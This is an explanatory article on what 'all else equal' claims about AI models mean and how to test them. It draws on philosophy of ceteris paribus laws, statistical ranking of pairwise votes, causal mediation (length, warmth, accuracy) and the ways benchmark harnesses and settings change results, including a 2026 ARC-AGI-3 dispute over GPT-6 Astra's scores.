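# All-else-equal comparisons of AI models and what their checklists leave out

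## What an all-else-equal claim about two models says

An all-else-equal claim about AI models is a claim that one model exceeds another on some trait when their other relevant properties are the same. The models are mostly large language models, programs that write an answer to whatever a user types. People who build, buy or regulate these models often compare them, but they usually drop the qualifier and just call one model safer or more honest than another.

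"All else equal" translates the Latin *ceteris paribus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase in economic writing back to Petrus Olivi in 1295. The economist Alfred Marshall made it popular in the late nineteenth century. He described temporarily putting inconvenient causes in a "pound", as one does with stray animals, so that he could study one cause by itself. He did not assume that these causes had no effect, and he meant to bring them back into the analysis later.

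### The parts of the claim

In the claim "Model A is more helpful than Model B, all else equal," the last phrase covers whatever the speaker has not listed. The claim has no definite meaning until we know which prompts and users are included, who judges which answer helped more, and what is held equal. Speakers tend to leave these details out.

The name "Model A" doesn't fully specify what was tested, because the same model gives different results under different instructions or workloads. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models degrade as their load grows, explains why comparisons need fixed conditions. If two models are tested under different conditions, the gap between their scores reflects the conditions as well as the models.

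The trait is harder to define. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a model's capability a construct, a social science term for a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Researchers infer a construct from several imperfect measurements, which should agree with one another more than with measurements of something else. If two mathematics tests both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. Helpfulness is also a construct, and a vaguer one than mathematical skill.

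Prompts and users matter because one model can be more helpful than another to programmers and less helpful to schoolchildren. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a public contest between models that answer in Basque. Members of the community typed prompts, read the answers and recorded which they preferred for content, for language or, where no clear winner emerged, for overall quality. One of the things held equal was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before the user's first message.

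### The vocabulary, with two flats

The remaining terms describe what people do whenever they choose between two complicated objects, such as when a family of five chooses between two flats.

A *dimension* is one property on which the flats can differ, such as the rent or the noise from the street. A *checklist* is the sheet on which the family scores each dimension separately and then adds up the scores; papers on AI often call it a rubric. An *overall verdict* is a choice made without adding anything up, as when the family leaves the second viewing and says "this one". The *judge* is whoever scores or chooses, which with language models may be a person or another model. One flat has *dominance* over the other if it is at least as good on every line of the checklist and better on at least one, for example if it is cheaper but otherwise the same. The family then doesn't need to decide how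 much rent a quiet street is worth.

Three more terms describe how a property can relate to the result. If the family saw one flat on a sunny Sunday and the other in the rain, the weather is a *confounder* because it differed between the viewings and affected the family's impression, and neither flat caused it. If the top-floor flat wins because it is bright, brightness is a *mediator*, a property through which the flat affects the verdict. Having enough bedrooms is a *constituent* because it is part of what "suits a family of five" means. A comparison that held the number of bedrooms equal would leave out part of that trait.

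In model comparisons, prompt difficulty is a typical confounder, answer length is a typical mediator, and accuracy is part of helpfulness. These need different treatment, so an analyst who holds all three equal will get a number that is hard to interpret.

### Two readings of "all else equal"

On the *closed* reading, the phrase covers only the dimensions that the speaker has named. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives an exact logical version of this reading. It starts from an explicit set of conditions and counts two situations as equal if every condition has the same truth value in both. The logic ignores any preference between situations that are not equal. In the paper's example, a person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, and boots are the condition to keep constant. She prefers the raincoat both when she has boots and when she doesn't. She would also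 take the umbrella with boots over the raincoat without them, but that does not count against her preference, because the boots changed.

An all-else-equal preference for Model A has to hold in every group of equal situations. If answer length is one of the factors held equal, Model A must come out ahead among short answers and also among long ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in its entry on ceteris paribus laws, that claims meant to hold at all values of the other factors are rarely true, because causes usually interact. An accurate claim therefore often needs a range, such as "for answers under 300 words". Each factor added to the list also leaves fewer pairs of answers that qualify as equal. In the limit, the only pairs left are identical answers, which give no basis for preferring either model.

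On the *open* reading, everything relevant is equal, whether or not anyone has named it. This reading is closer to ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls the interpretation of "all else being equal" the core problem of such preferences, and gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisonous and the white is not. People don't mention poison when they state a taste in wine; listeners assume that exception, along with others that neither party could list in full.

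(There is also a looser sense, "all else being normal", which van Benthem and colleagues take care to keep apart: red wine over white, unless one is eating fish. A person who means that Model A is more helpful in everyday use is making a claim of this sort. It says nothing about unusual cases, and it does not require the two models' answers to match on anything.)

The readings differ most in what would refute them. A tester can check a closed claim by collecting pairs of answers that match on the listed dimensions and counting which model wins. An open claim can't be checked this way, because the tester can match answers only on dimensions that somebody has thought of, and a defender can always respond to an unfavorable result by saying that something else was not equal. Philosophers have found the same problem in laws such as "birds can fly, other things being right", whose possible exceptions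 no finite list will cover. Read strictly, the law is false, since some birds cannot fly. With "if nothing interferes" attached, it risks being true of anything. The claim "more helpful, all else equal" has the same problem unless someone says what "all else" includes.

So a test supports a closed claim, while the audience usually hears an open one. The two differ in the *omitted dimensions*, which matter to the claim but which the comparison neither measures nor holds equal. A *specified dimension* is one that the comparison names and either measures or holds equal. Omitted dimensions can matter a lot. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users, a behavior that its pre-release tests had not specifically measured.

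### Comparing answers in pairs

Helpfulness is hard to measure directly, so researchers often ask judges to compare answers. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where users make these comparisons. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes before seeing the models' names. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The designers asked for an overall verdict instead of a checklist because they saw no easy way to get so many different people to apply one grading rubric consistently.

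A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. The usual tool for turning one into the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If Model A has strength *a* and Model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

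When the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and each side wins half the time. If A wins 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A is 0.405 stronger than B. Adding ten to both strengths changes no prediction because only their difference matters, so Chiang and colleagues can set one model's strength to zero and express the rest relative to it. They then look for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

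The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the differences in strength add up to 0.81, and A should beat C about 69% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the assumptions behind such predictions, including that pairs are sampled without bias and that a chain of match-ups links every model to every other. Because the formula gives each model a single strength, it also can't show that a model beats its rival on computer code but loses to it on letters of condolence. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the mix of prompts.

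The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate terms for accuracy, length, layout or tone. Users vote on whole answers, which mix these together, so a plain Bradley-Terry strength is an all-things-considered result. An all-else-equal claim requires further work.

### Making things equal

Two models almost never differ in only one property, because training changes a model's behaviour as a whole. A change that makes answers more accurate may also make them longer or more cautious. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a Model A that gives good code and unbiased facts in terse replies, and a Model B that is less correct but writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. They judge A better on substance and B better on style. When they adjusted Chatbot Arena's ranking for length and formatting, several models changed places.

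An analyst can make conditions equal when designing the test or adjust for the differences afterwards. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a case where either would work. A router, which is a program that decides which model receives which prompt, sends the harder prompts to the larger model. To use invented numbers, suppose the larger model handles 90% of easy prompts and 60% of hard ones well, and the smaller model 80% and 40%. If 80% of the prompts sent to the larger model are hard, but only 20% of those sent to the smaller one, the larger model scores 66% and the smaller 72%, even though the larger is better on both kinds of prompt. The analyst can avoid this by sending every prompt to both models, or correct for it by scoring easy and hard prompts separately and averaging the two scores with equal weights, which gives the larger model 75% and the smaller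 60%.

Experimental design can go further and vary one feature at a time. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines which numbers, names and other items language models favour. Larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so a preference for one looks like a preference for the other. The researchers therefore built minimal pairs, in which one feature varies while "all other identified features" stay as constant as possible. A statistical model fitted to the ordinary, unmatched choices predicted the win rates in these pairs well, with a correlation of 0.941 for numbers and 0.884 for names. This agreement is encouraging, but a page of medical advice has far more features than a number. Even this careful comparison stays on the closed reading, because it covers only the features the researchers identified.

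Random assignment comes closest to the open one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes sending a user's prompt to both models, showing the user only one of the two answers at random, and asking for a rating. Over many users, the groups rating each model will have a similar mix of moods, skills and expectations, including differences nobody thought to record, so the tester does not need to know which differences matter.

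Randomisation cannot balance features that the model itself produces, such as the length, warmth or flattery of its answers. The philosophers' definition of a comparative ceteris paribus law doesn't require these to be equal, since it holds constant only the factors that the cause under study does not influence. By that definition, answers of different lengths do not violate "all else equal", though many people who use the phrase about models would say they do. Li and colleagues treat length as a confounder and concede that what counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. In the terms used here, length is a mediator, because the model writes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teaching experiment with the same difficulty, in which a new method beats the old one only because its novelty motivated the teachers. A model can likewise win a perfectly randomised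 comparison of helpfulness by flattering its judges, and the experiment will not reveal this unless someone decided beforehand to hold flattery equal.

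## Deciding what to hold equal and wording the claim

Flattery is one of many properties a tester has to decide about before the test starts, because two models differ in dozens of ways. The tester can measure each difference, hold it equal, or let it vary, either deliberately or by ignoring it, and accept its effect on the result.

A tester who holds too little equal leaves confounders in the comparison. If Model A gets easier prompts or more patient judges, its score partly reflects them. Holding too much equal is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose a tester matches the answers on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and only then asks which one helped more. Those properties make up most of helpfulness, so the winner is decided by whatever difference remains, perhaps a friendlier greeting, and the result is almost no evidence about helpfulness as users understand it.

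If a tester matched answers on every property, only identical answers would remain, so some properties must be allowed to differ. As a starting point, the tester should hold equal whatever the models did not cause, such as the prompts, and measure the properties that make up the trait. Mediators are harder, because whether to hold them equal depends on what the tester wants to know.

### Six properties that need a decision

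Accuracy is part of helpfulness, so a comparison of helpfulness should by default measure it, separately from the overall verdict. Judges can reward only the accuracy they notice, and a layperson reading about drug interactions may not notice much. Holding accuracy equal makes sense when the question is narrower, such as which of two equally correct explanations students prefer. That result is about exposition, so the claim should use that word instead of "helpful".

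Length is harder to decide on, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs or just more words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared concise and detailed GPT-4 answers with reference answers. Human judges preferred the concise answers to the standard references about 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62%. Against references of similar length, the figures were 30% and 56%, so matching the lengths narrowed the gap but did not close it. Testers can let length vary if they want to know how people will like the model in daily use, since users will get the long answers too, but should hold it equal if they suspect that judges are rewarding padding.

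Someone writing to a bereavement service needs warmth, while someone who wants a spreadsheet formula fixed probably doesn't. Whether warmth is a constituent to measure or a matter of style that the tester may hold equal therefore depends on the users chosen for the comparison. Letting warmth vary without recording it is risky because a warm tone can make judges more forgiving of errors.

How a tester scores refusals can change which model scores higher. Suppose Model A answers 95 of 100 harmless prompts with an average score of 7, and Model B answers 70 with an average of 7.5. If the tester drops the refusals, Model B scores higher. If a refusal scores zero, Model A averages 6.65 and Model B 5.25. Comparing only the prompts that both models answered holds refusals equal but leaves out much of what users would experience. The scoring has to change for prompts where a refusal is the right response,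 so the tester should keep those prompts separate from the harmless ones and measure refusals on both.

Speed depends partly on the model and partly on the machines that run it and how busy they are. For a claim about the quality of answers, the tester can hide speed by showing both answers only once both are finished. Holding speed equal with a time limit may put some models at an unfair disadvantage, because they spend extra time reasoning before they answer and that reasoning may be what makes them better. Reporting speed beside the verdict is usually enough.

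A company can halve a model's price without changing the model, so price is not part of what "helpful" means. Buyers still care about price, and they may want a comparison at equal cost. If Model B costs a third as much as Model A, the price of one answer from Model A buys three from Model B. The test then compares Model A's one answer with the best of Model B's three, which is fair only if the buyer can tell which of the three is best.

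### The effect of switching models, with length free or fixed

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the choice about mediators with a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find out how much the drug will benefit the population, given how people already use aspirin, an analyst needs the drug's *total effect*, including any effect of the aspirin. To decide whether doctors should encourage aspirin during the treatment, the analyst needs the drug's effect at a fixed dose of aspirin, once with it and once without. Pearl calls this a *controlled direct effect*.

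For models, length can take the place of the aspirin:

total effect = average verdict on A's answers − average verdict on B's answers, with each model writing as it normally does

controlled direct effect at length *z* = the same difference when both models' answers have length *z*

A firm that will install the model as it comes should look at the total effect. If the firm's app has room for only 100 words, it should look at the controlled effect at 100 words, which may differ from the effect at 600. Pearl points out that the chosen level makes no difference in a linear system, where the effects add. In other systems, the analyst has to pick the level that matches the policy being considered.

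Many people who complain that a model "only wins because it's wordy" have in mind another quantity, Pearl's *natural direct effect*. For a drug, this effect is measured with each patient's aspirin fixed at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug. In a model comparison, each of Model A's answers would get the length of Model B's answer to the same prompt. The benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates something similar by statistical adjustment. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the benchmark predicts which answer the judge would prefer if the model's output were as long as the baseline's.

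Medical researchers can rarely measure a natural direct effect, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. This is easier with models, because a tester can send a prompt to Model B, count the words in its answer, and ask Model A for an answer of that length. But *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) warns that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. A tester can ask a model for 200 words, cut its answer off after 200 words, or have an editor condense it to 200 words, and the choice could change which model wins.

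Even the adjusted figures depend on how the model writes. When *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length it requested from one model, the model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, so testers should state one in the prompt. Adjustment also requires each model to have produced both short and long answers, because otherwise, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes, the effect of length on its win rate can't be estimated. In one of that paper's own experiments, answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and the paper cautions that the length-controlled score may therefore be inaccurate.

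### When the answer depends on the level

Sometimes no single effect exists to be found. Suppose that judges give these average scores out of ten (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 7 | 8 |
| Inaccurate answers | 3 | 2 |

Warmth raises an answer's score by a point if the answer is accurate but lowers it by a point if the answer is inaccurate, perhaps because judges resent a friendly answer that misleads them. The claim "Warmer is better, all else equal" is therefore true only for accurate answers.

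Averaging produces a single number, but the number depends on the mix. If a share *p* of the answers is accurate, then

average gain from warmth = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

The gain from warmth is 0.8 when answers are 90% accurate, zero at 50%, and negative below that. Two testers could therefore run the same experiment, one on a strong model and the other on a weak one, and report opposite findings without either making a mistake.

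The gain of 0.8 also depends on the assumption that making answers warmer doesn't change their accuracy. If training a model to be warmer instead lowers its accuracy from 90% to 80%, the plain model averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 and the warm one averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. The total effect of the training is then only 0.2, while the natural direct effect, with accuracy kept at the plain model's 90%, is still 0.8.

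Subtracting suggests that the lost accuracy lowered the score by 0.6, but that figure applies only to warm answers, where accuracy adds six points. The same loss would lower the score of plain answers by 0.4, because accuracy adds only four points there. When two properties interact like this, the total can't be divided into a share for each.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give the condition that the warmth claim breaks in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). One dimension is *preferentially independent* of the others if its levels keep the same ranking wherever the others are fixed. Let *y* and *y′* be any two levels of the dimension in question, and *z* and *z′* any two settings of everything else. Then:

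if (*y*, *z*) is at least as good as (*y′*, *z*), then (*y*, *z′*) is at least as good as (*y′*, *z′*)

Warmth fails this condition because warm answers beat plain ones when both are accurate (8 against 7) but lose to them when both are inaccurate (2 against 3). Accurate answers beat inaccurate ones whether they are plain (7 against 3) or warm (8 against 2), so "more accurate is better, all else equal" needs no qualification here.

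If a dimension fails, the tester can still state the preference by attaching a condition. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) proposes a graph for recording such conditional preferences, each of which is read as holding all else equal. Each dimension is a node with a table of preferences, and arrows run to it from the dimensions those preferences depend on. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) repeats a common example of someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Under the definition in that paper, a conditional preference has to hold at every setting of the dimensions it doesn't mention. For example, "If the answer is accurate, a warm tone is better than a plain one" would have to be true of short and long answers, and of answers for children and for lawyers.

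For the invented scores, the network has an arrow from accuracy to warmth and three statements: accurate beats inaccurate; if accurate, warm beats plain; if inaccurate, plain beats warm. Changing one dimension at a time ranks all four combinations, from best to worst, as accurate and warm, accurate and plain, inaccurate and plain, and inaccurate and warm. If warmth were always better, the statements alone would not decide between an accurate plain answer and an inaccurate warm one, and the tester would need weights.

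These networks get hard to use as they grow. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that finding the best possible outcome takes little time if the arrows never form a loop. Deciding which of two given outcomes is better is NP-hard even then, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Model comparisons require this second task. With half a dozen dimensions, though, a computer can check all the possibilities.

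### The additive fallacy

Ethicists often try to isolate one factor by comparing two cases that are otherwise alike. In a pair by James Rachels (1975), two men each stand to inherit if their own young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

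In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to drawing a general conclusion from a pair of cases. Doing so requires that a factor which makes a difference in one case makes a difference in every case, so that a single pair without a difference would show that the factor never matters. This would be reasonable if each factor added a fixed amount to a total, but factors can also change one another's importance. For example, killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting him die, while killing a bystander is far worse than letting one die. Comparing only cases with attackers would not reveal this difference.

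*The Significance of Value Additivity* cites the philosopher G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. One of the paper's examples is a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individuals.

Kagan's objection applies to a tester who matches answers carefully, tests only accurate ones, and then claims that warmth improves answers. Better matching would not fix the error, which is extending the result to inaccurate answers. The objection applies equally to a null result. Even if warmth made no difference to answers about tax law, it could still matter to people asking about a diagnosis.

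The objection doesn't apply to every comparison. An average over a stated population requires only that the tested mix of answers resemble the mix in use, not that warmth have the same effect on every answer. The objection also doesn't apply to a claim restricted to accurate answers. Many all-else-equal claims are only about direction. If warmth had raised the scores of inaccurate answers from 3 to 3.2 instead of lowering them, its effect would not be constant, but "warmer is better" would still be true for both accurate and inaccurate answers. Such claims need only preferential independence, which is weaker than additivity because it allows the size of the effect to vary as long as its direction stays the same.

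Differences in the size of a gain also depend on the scoring scale. Stretching the low end of the scale could turn a gain of 0.2 into a gain of 1, but it can't remove a reversal as long as better answers keep higher scores. It therefore makes sense to look for reversals first. If there are three or more dimensions and testers find that every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, a theorem in Keeney and Raiffa's book shows that, under some technical conditions, a sum of separate scores can reproduce the ranking.

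### Other things equal, or other things right

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separates two meanings of *ceteris paribus* that people tend to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a *comparative* claim requires the other factors to be the same in both cases, at whatever level. For example, "More alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares two drivers who are otherwise alike. An *exclusive* claim requires certain factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no significant force other than the sun's gravity acts on them. Subjecting two planets to the same extra force would not meet that condition.

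Most claims about models mix comparative and exclusive conditions. "Warmer answers are better, all else equal" is worded as a comparative claim, but with the invented scores it is true only if we add an exclusive condition, that the answers contain no errors. Schurz calls this a restricted comparative claim. The sentence has to include the restriction, because a listener who hears only "all else equal" will assume that any level of error is acceptable as long as both answers share it.

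The two meanings also call for different evidence. In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws*, Schurz (2014) takes an "others being equal" claim to hold for all values of the remaining factors, and an "others being right" claim to hold for only some. One reliable reversal therefore refutes an "others being equal" claim, but no failure can refute an "others being right" claim unless the speaker has specified which conditions are right.

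### Whether an open clause empties the claim

In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) turn this worry into a general argument against *ceteris paribus* laws. Nobody can predict from the law "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" that a particular F is a G, or even how likely it is to be one, because other things might not be equal. To get a prediction, the tester has to assume that they are. If the tester can check that assumption, they can write the checkable condition into the law and delete "other things being equal". If they can't, the prediction rests on something untestable, so it can't test the law.

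Earman and colleagues do not conclude that all-else-equal claims are useless. They suggest that when a cancer specialist says smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, the sentence is a loose way of pointing to the specialist's testable evidence, such as disease rates and laboratory results. Similarly, "Model A is more helpful, all else equal" is worth as much as the test results the speaker can produce when asked.

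In reply, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare the clause to a cheque, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whoever uses it promises to explain every counterexample by some factor for which there is independent evidence. If Model A loses a test and its maker blames a faulty server, the fault must appear in the server's logs. This requirement rules out some excuses, but it also allows claims it should exclude. Philosophers have pointed out that "all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal" meets it, because the material of a wooden ball explains why the ball doesn't conduct. Likewise, someone could claim that models with short names are more helpful and explain each exception by the model's training.

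*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange, 2002) gives the most practical defence of open clauses. It argues that an open clause has a definite meaning if its users share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance and can apply it before they know the result. A runner who claims a four-minute mile, barring mud, injuries and similar mishaps, has made a real claim. If he then fails on a dry track in good health and blames the date, he shows that he attached no definite meaning to the clause. Lange adds that speakers need to know only the disturbances that are common and large enough to matter for their purpose. Scientists used Boyle's law of gases long before they knew every small influence that makes real gases depart from it.

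Whether this rescues claims about AI models depends on a shared understanding of what counts as a disturbance. Chemists largely agree on what disturbs a gas, but people who compare language models do not even agree on whether a difference in length is a disturbance or part of the result. For now, the objection by Earman and colleagues has more force here than in chemistry, and a tester does best to list the disturbances before seeing any scores.

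According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock argue that a generalisation can explain and predict without holding everywhere, as long as it keeps holding when someone intervenes to change its variables within some range. A wider range makes it a better generalisation. For the warmth claim, it is therefore useful to report the range of accuracy, length and subject over which warmth kept its advantage.

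Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, suggests that evidence can verify or refute at least some all-else-equal claims "in the limit". Roughly, an investigator who keeps testing will eventually settle on the right answer, without necessarily knowing when that has happened. This answers the objection that such claims are untestable in principle, but it is little help to a buyer who must choose a model within days.

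### A wording that someone can test

The practical remedy is to replace "all else equal" with the conditions of the test, and to list the known gaps separately. The blanks are in italics:

> *Judge* preferred Model A to Model B on *trait* in *share* of comparisons drawn from *population*. The testers measured *properties and results*. They held *properties* equal at *levels*. They did not examine *properties*.

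The level needs its own blank because a result at one level of a property such as warmth may reverse at another. The last blank can never be complete, since testers can't list properties they haven't thought of, but it should at least include every property they considered and did not hold equal.

Filled in for an invented test, the claim reads:

> Three reference librarians, who did not know which model wrote which answer, judged Model A more helpful than Model B in 58% of 1,000 comparisons. The comparisons used questions that adults sent in English to a public library's help desk in March 2026. The testers gave both models the library's standard instructions as the system prompt and kept every answer between 150 and 200 words. They measured factual accuracy at 91% for Model A and 90% for Model B. They did not examine warmth, flattery, layout, speed, price, follow-up questions or questions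 in other languages.

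## Running both models under the same conditions

The testers in the library example gave both models the same system prompt, so they learned which model does better in the library's present setup. If they had let each model's maker write the prompt, they would have learned which does better once somebody has adapted the setup to the model. Testers face the same choice with every other setting of a test, and the two options usually support different claims.

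### Prompts, settings and tools

Giving both models the same prompts is usually right, because most people don't reword their questions to suit a model. It can go wrong when the prompt also demands a particular format. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) examined whether agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and call on tools such as a translator, take the same steps when the task comes in another language. A program identified the steps by looking for a fixed pattern in the output, and by that measure OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B seemed to fail. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy twenty-sixfold, although its accuracy on the outputs the program could read barely changed. Results from the original prompt could therefore support a claim about following a format without help, but a claim about solving the tasks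 needed the examples or a better program.

The tester may not control the system prompt. Most chat products put a hidden one before the user's first message, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). A tester who types the same instructions into two chat websites therefore adds them to two different sets of hidden instructions. This is a reasonable way to compare two products, but to support a claim about the models themselves, the tester needs access that allows them to set the whole system prompt.

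Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, control how a model picks each next word. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, and higher values give less probable words a better chance. Mukherjee and colleagues ranked four models by how much their steps changed with the language. Llama 4 Maverick changed most at temperature zero but ranked third at 0.5, while Qwen3 changed least at zero and most at 0.5. Nothing else about the models or tasks had changed. A comparison at one shared temperature therefore supports a claim about that temperature only, while a comparison at each maker's recommended setting supports a claim about the models as most developers will run them. If the ranking stays the same at several temperatures, the tester can report it without limiting the claim to one temperature.

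A token budget limits how much a model may write, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mukherjee and colleagues would have estimated the effect of language at 0.0625 on their similarity scale if they had reused old runs with unequal budgets. With equal budgets, they estimated it at 0.0878. Models given the same token budget can still differ in how much they cost to run. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a shared token limit allows two and a half times the spending on Astra. A shared limit suits a claim about how well models use a given amount of writing, but a buyer with a fixed amount to spend is better served by a comparison at equal spending.

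Changing the tools a model can use can affect its score as much as changing the model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests for AI systems, turns off code execution and web search by default, partly because a search could leak its unpublished puzzles. Its results therefore support claims about what models can do unaided. A company whose staff will use a model with a code interpreter should test it with one and report the result as that of the model and the tool together.

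### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A model's *harness* is the software around it in a test. It determines what the model sees, which tools it has, what it can remember and when it must stop. In September 2026, ARC Prize showed how much the harness can matter when it ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people.

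ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. The table gives the scores and the costs (to the nearest $100) at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

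| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

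The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harness makes a difference of 35.9 points at "max" effort and 80.5 points at "low". Effort matters a lot on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the other, so the harness has no single effect, just as warmth had no single effect in the previous section's invented scores.

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI put the higher score, 99.9%, first and said that Astra "saturates" the test. News reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done this too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That gap is still very large, and it supports the claim that Astra is better than Sol at these games when both get the same bare interface.

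It is harder to tell whether that interface is neutral. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness of the time handicapped Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT. When the company kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

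An identical harness can suit one model better than another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the shared harness unintentionally favored Anthropic's model. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, answered that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

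Chollet seems to draw the line in the right place. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game the harness's builders knew, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A score from a harness like that mostly measures the work of the people who wrote the harness. If such a harness brings two models close to 100%, the test can also no longer rank them. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

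OpenAI's correction did not produce a like-for-like result either. Its 38.3% for Sol looks better than Opus 5's official 30.2%, but OpenAI used its own harness and the public games, whereas ARC Prize's verified leaderboard uses mostly private games. The choice of games matters, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, both with the official harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the matched figures, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol, though Sol's score includes the effect of any handicap the harness imposed.

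If the budget allows, the best remedy is to test both models on a shared harness and again with each maker's own settings. If Model A wins both times, the choice between these setups doesn't change the winner. If the winner changes, the tester should report both results.

### Attempts, dates and versions

A model that solves a puzzle on 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so a comparison is invalid if one model gets five attempts and the other gets one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for OpenAI's o3 with six samples per task and with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute, and lists the two as separate conditions. Evaluators can give both models the same number of attempts to compare how reliable they are, or give each model as many as it can use to compare what they are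 able to solve.

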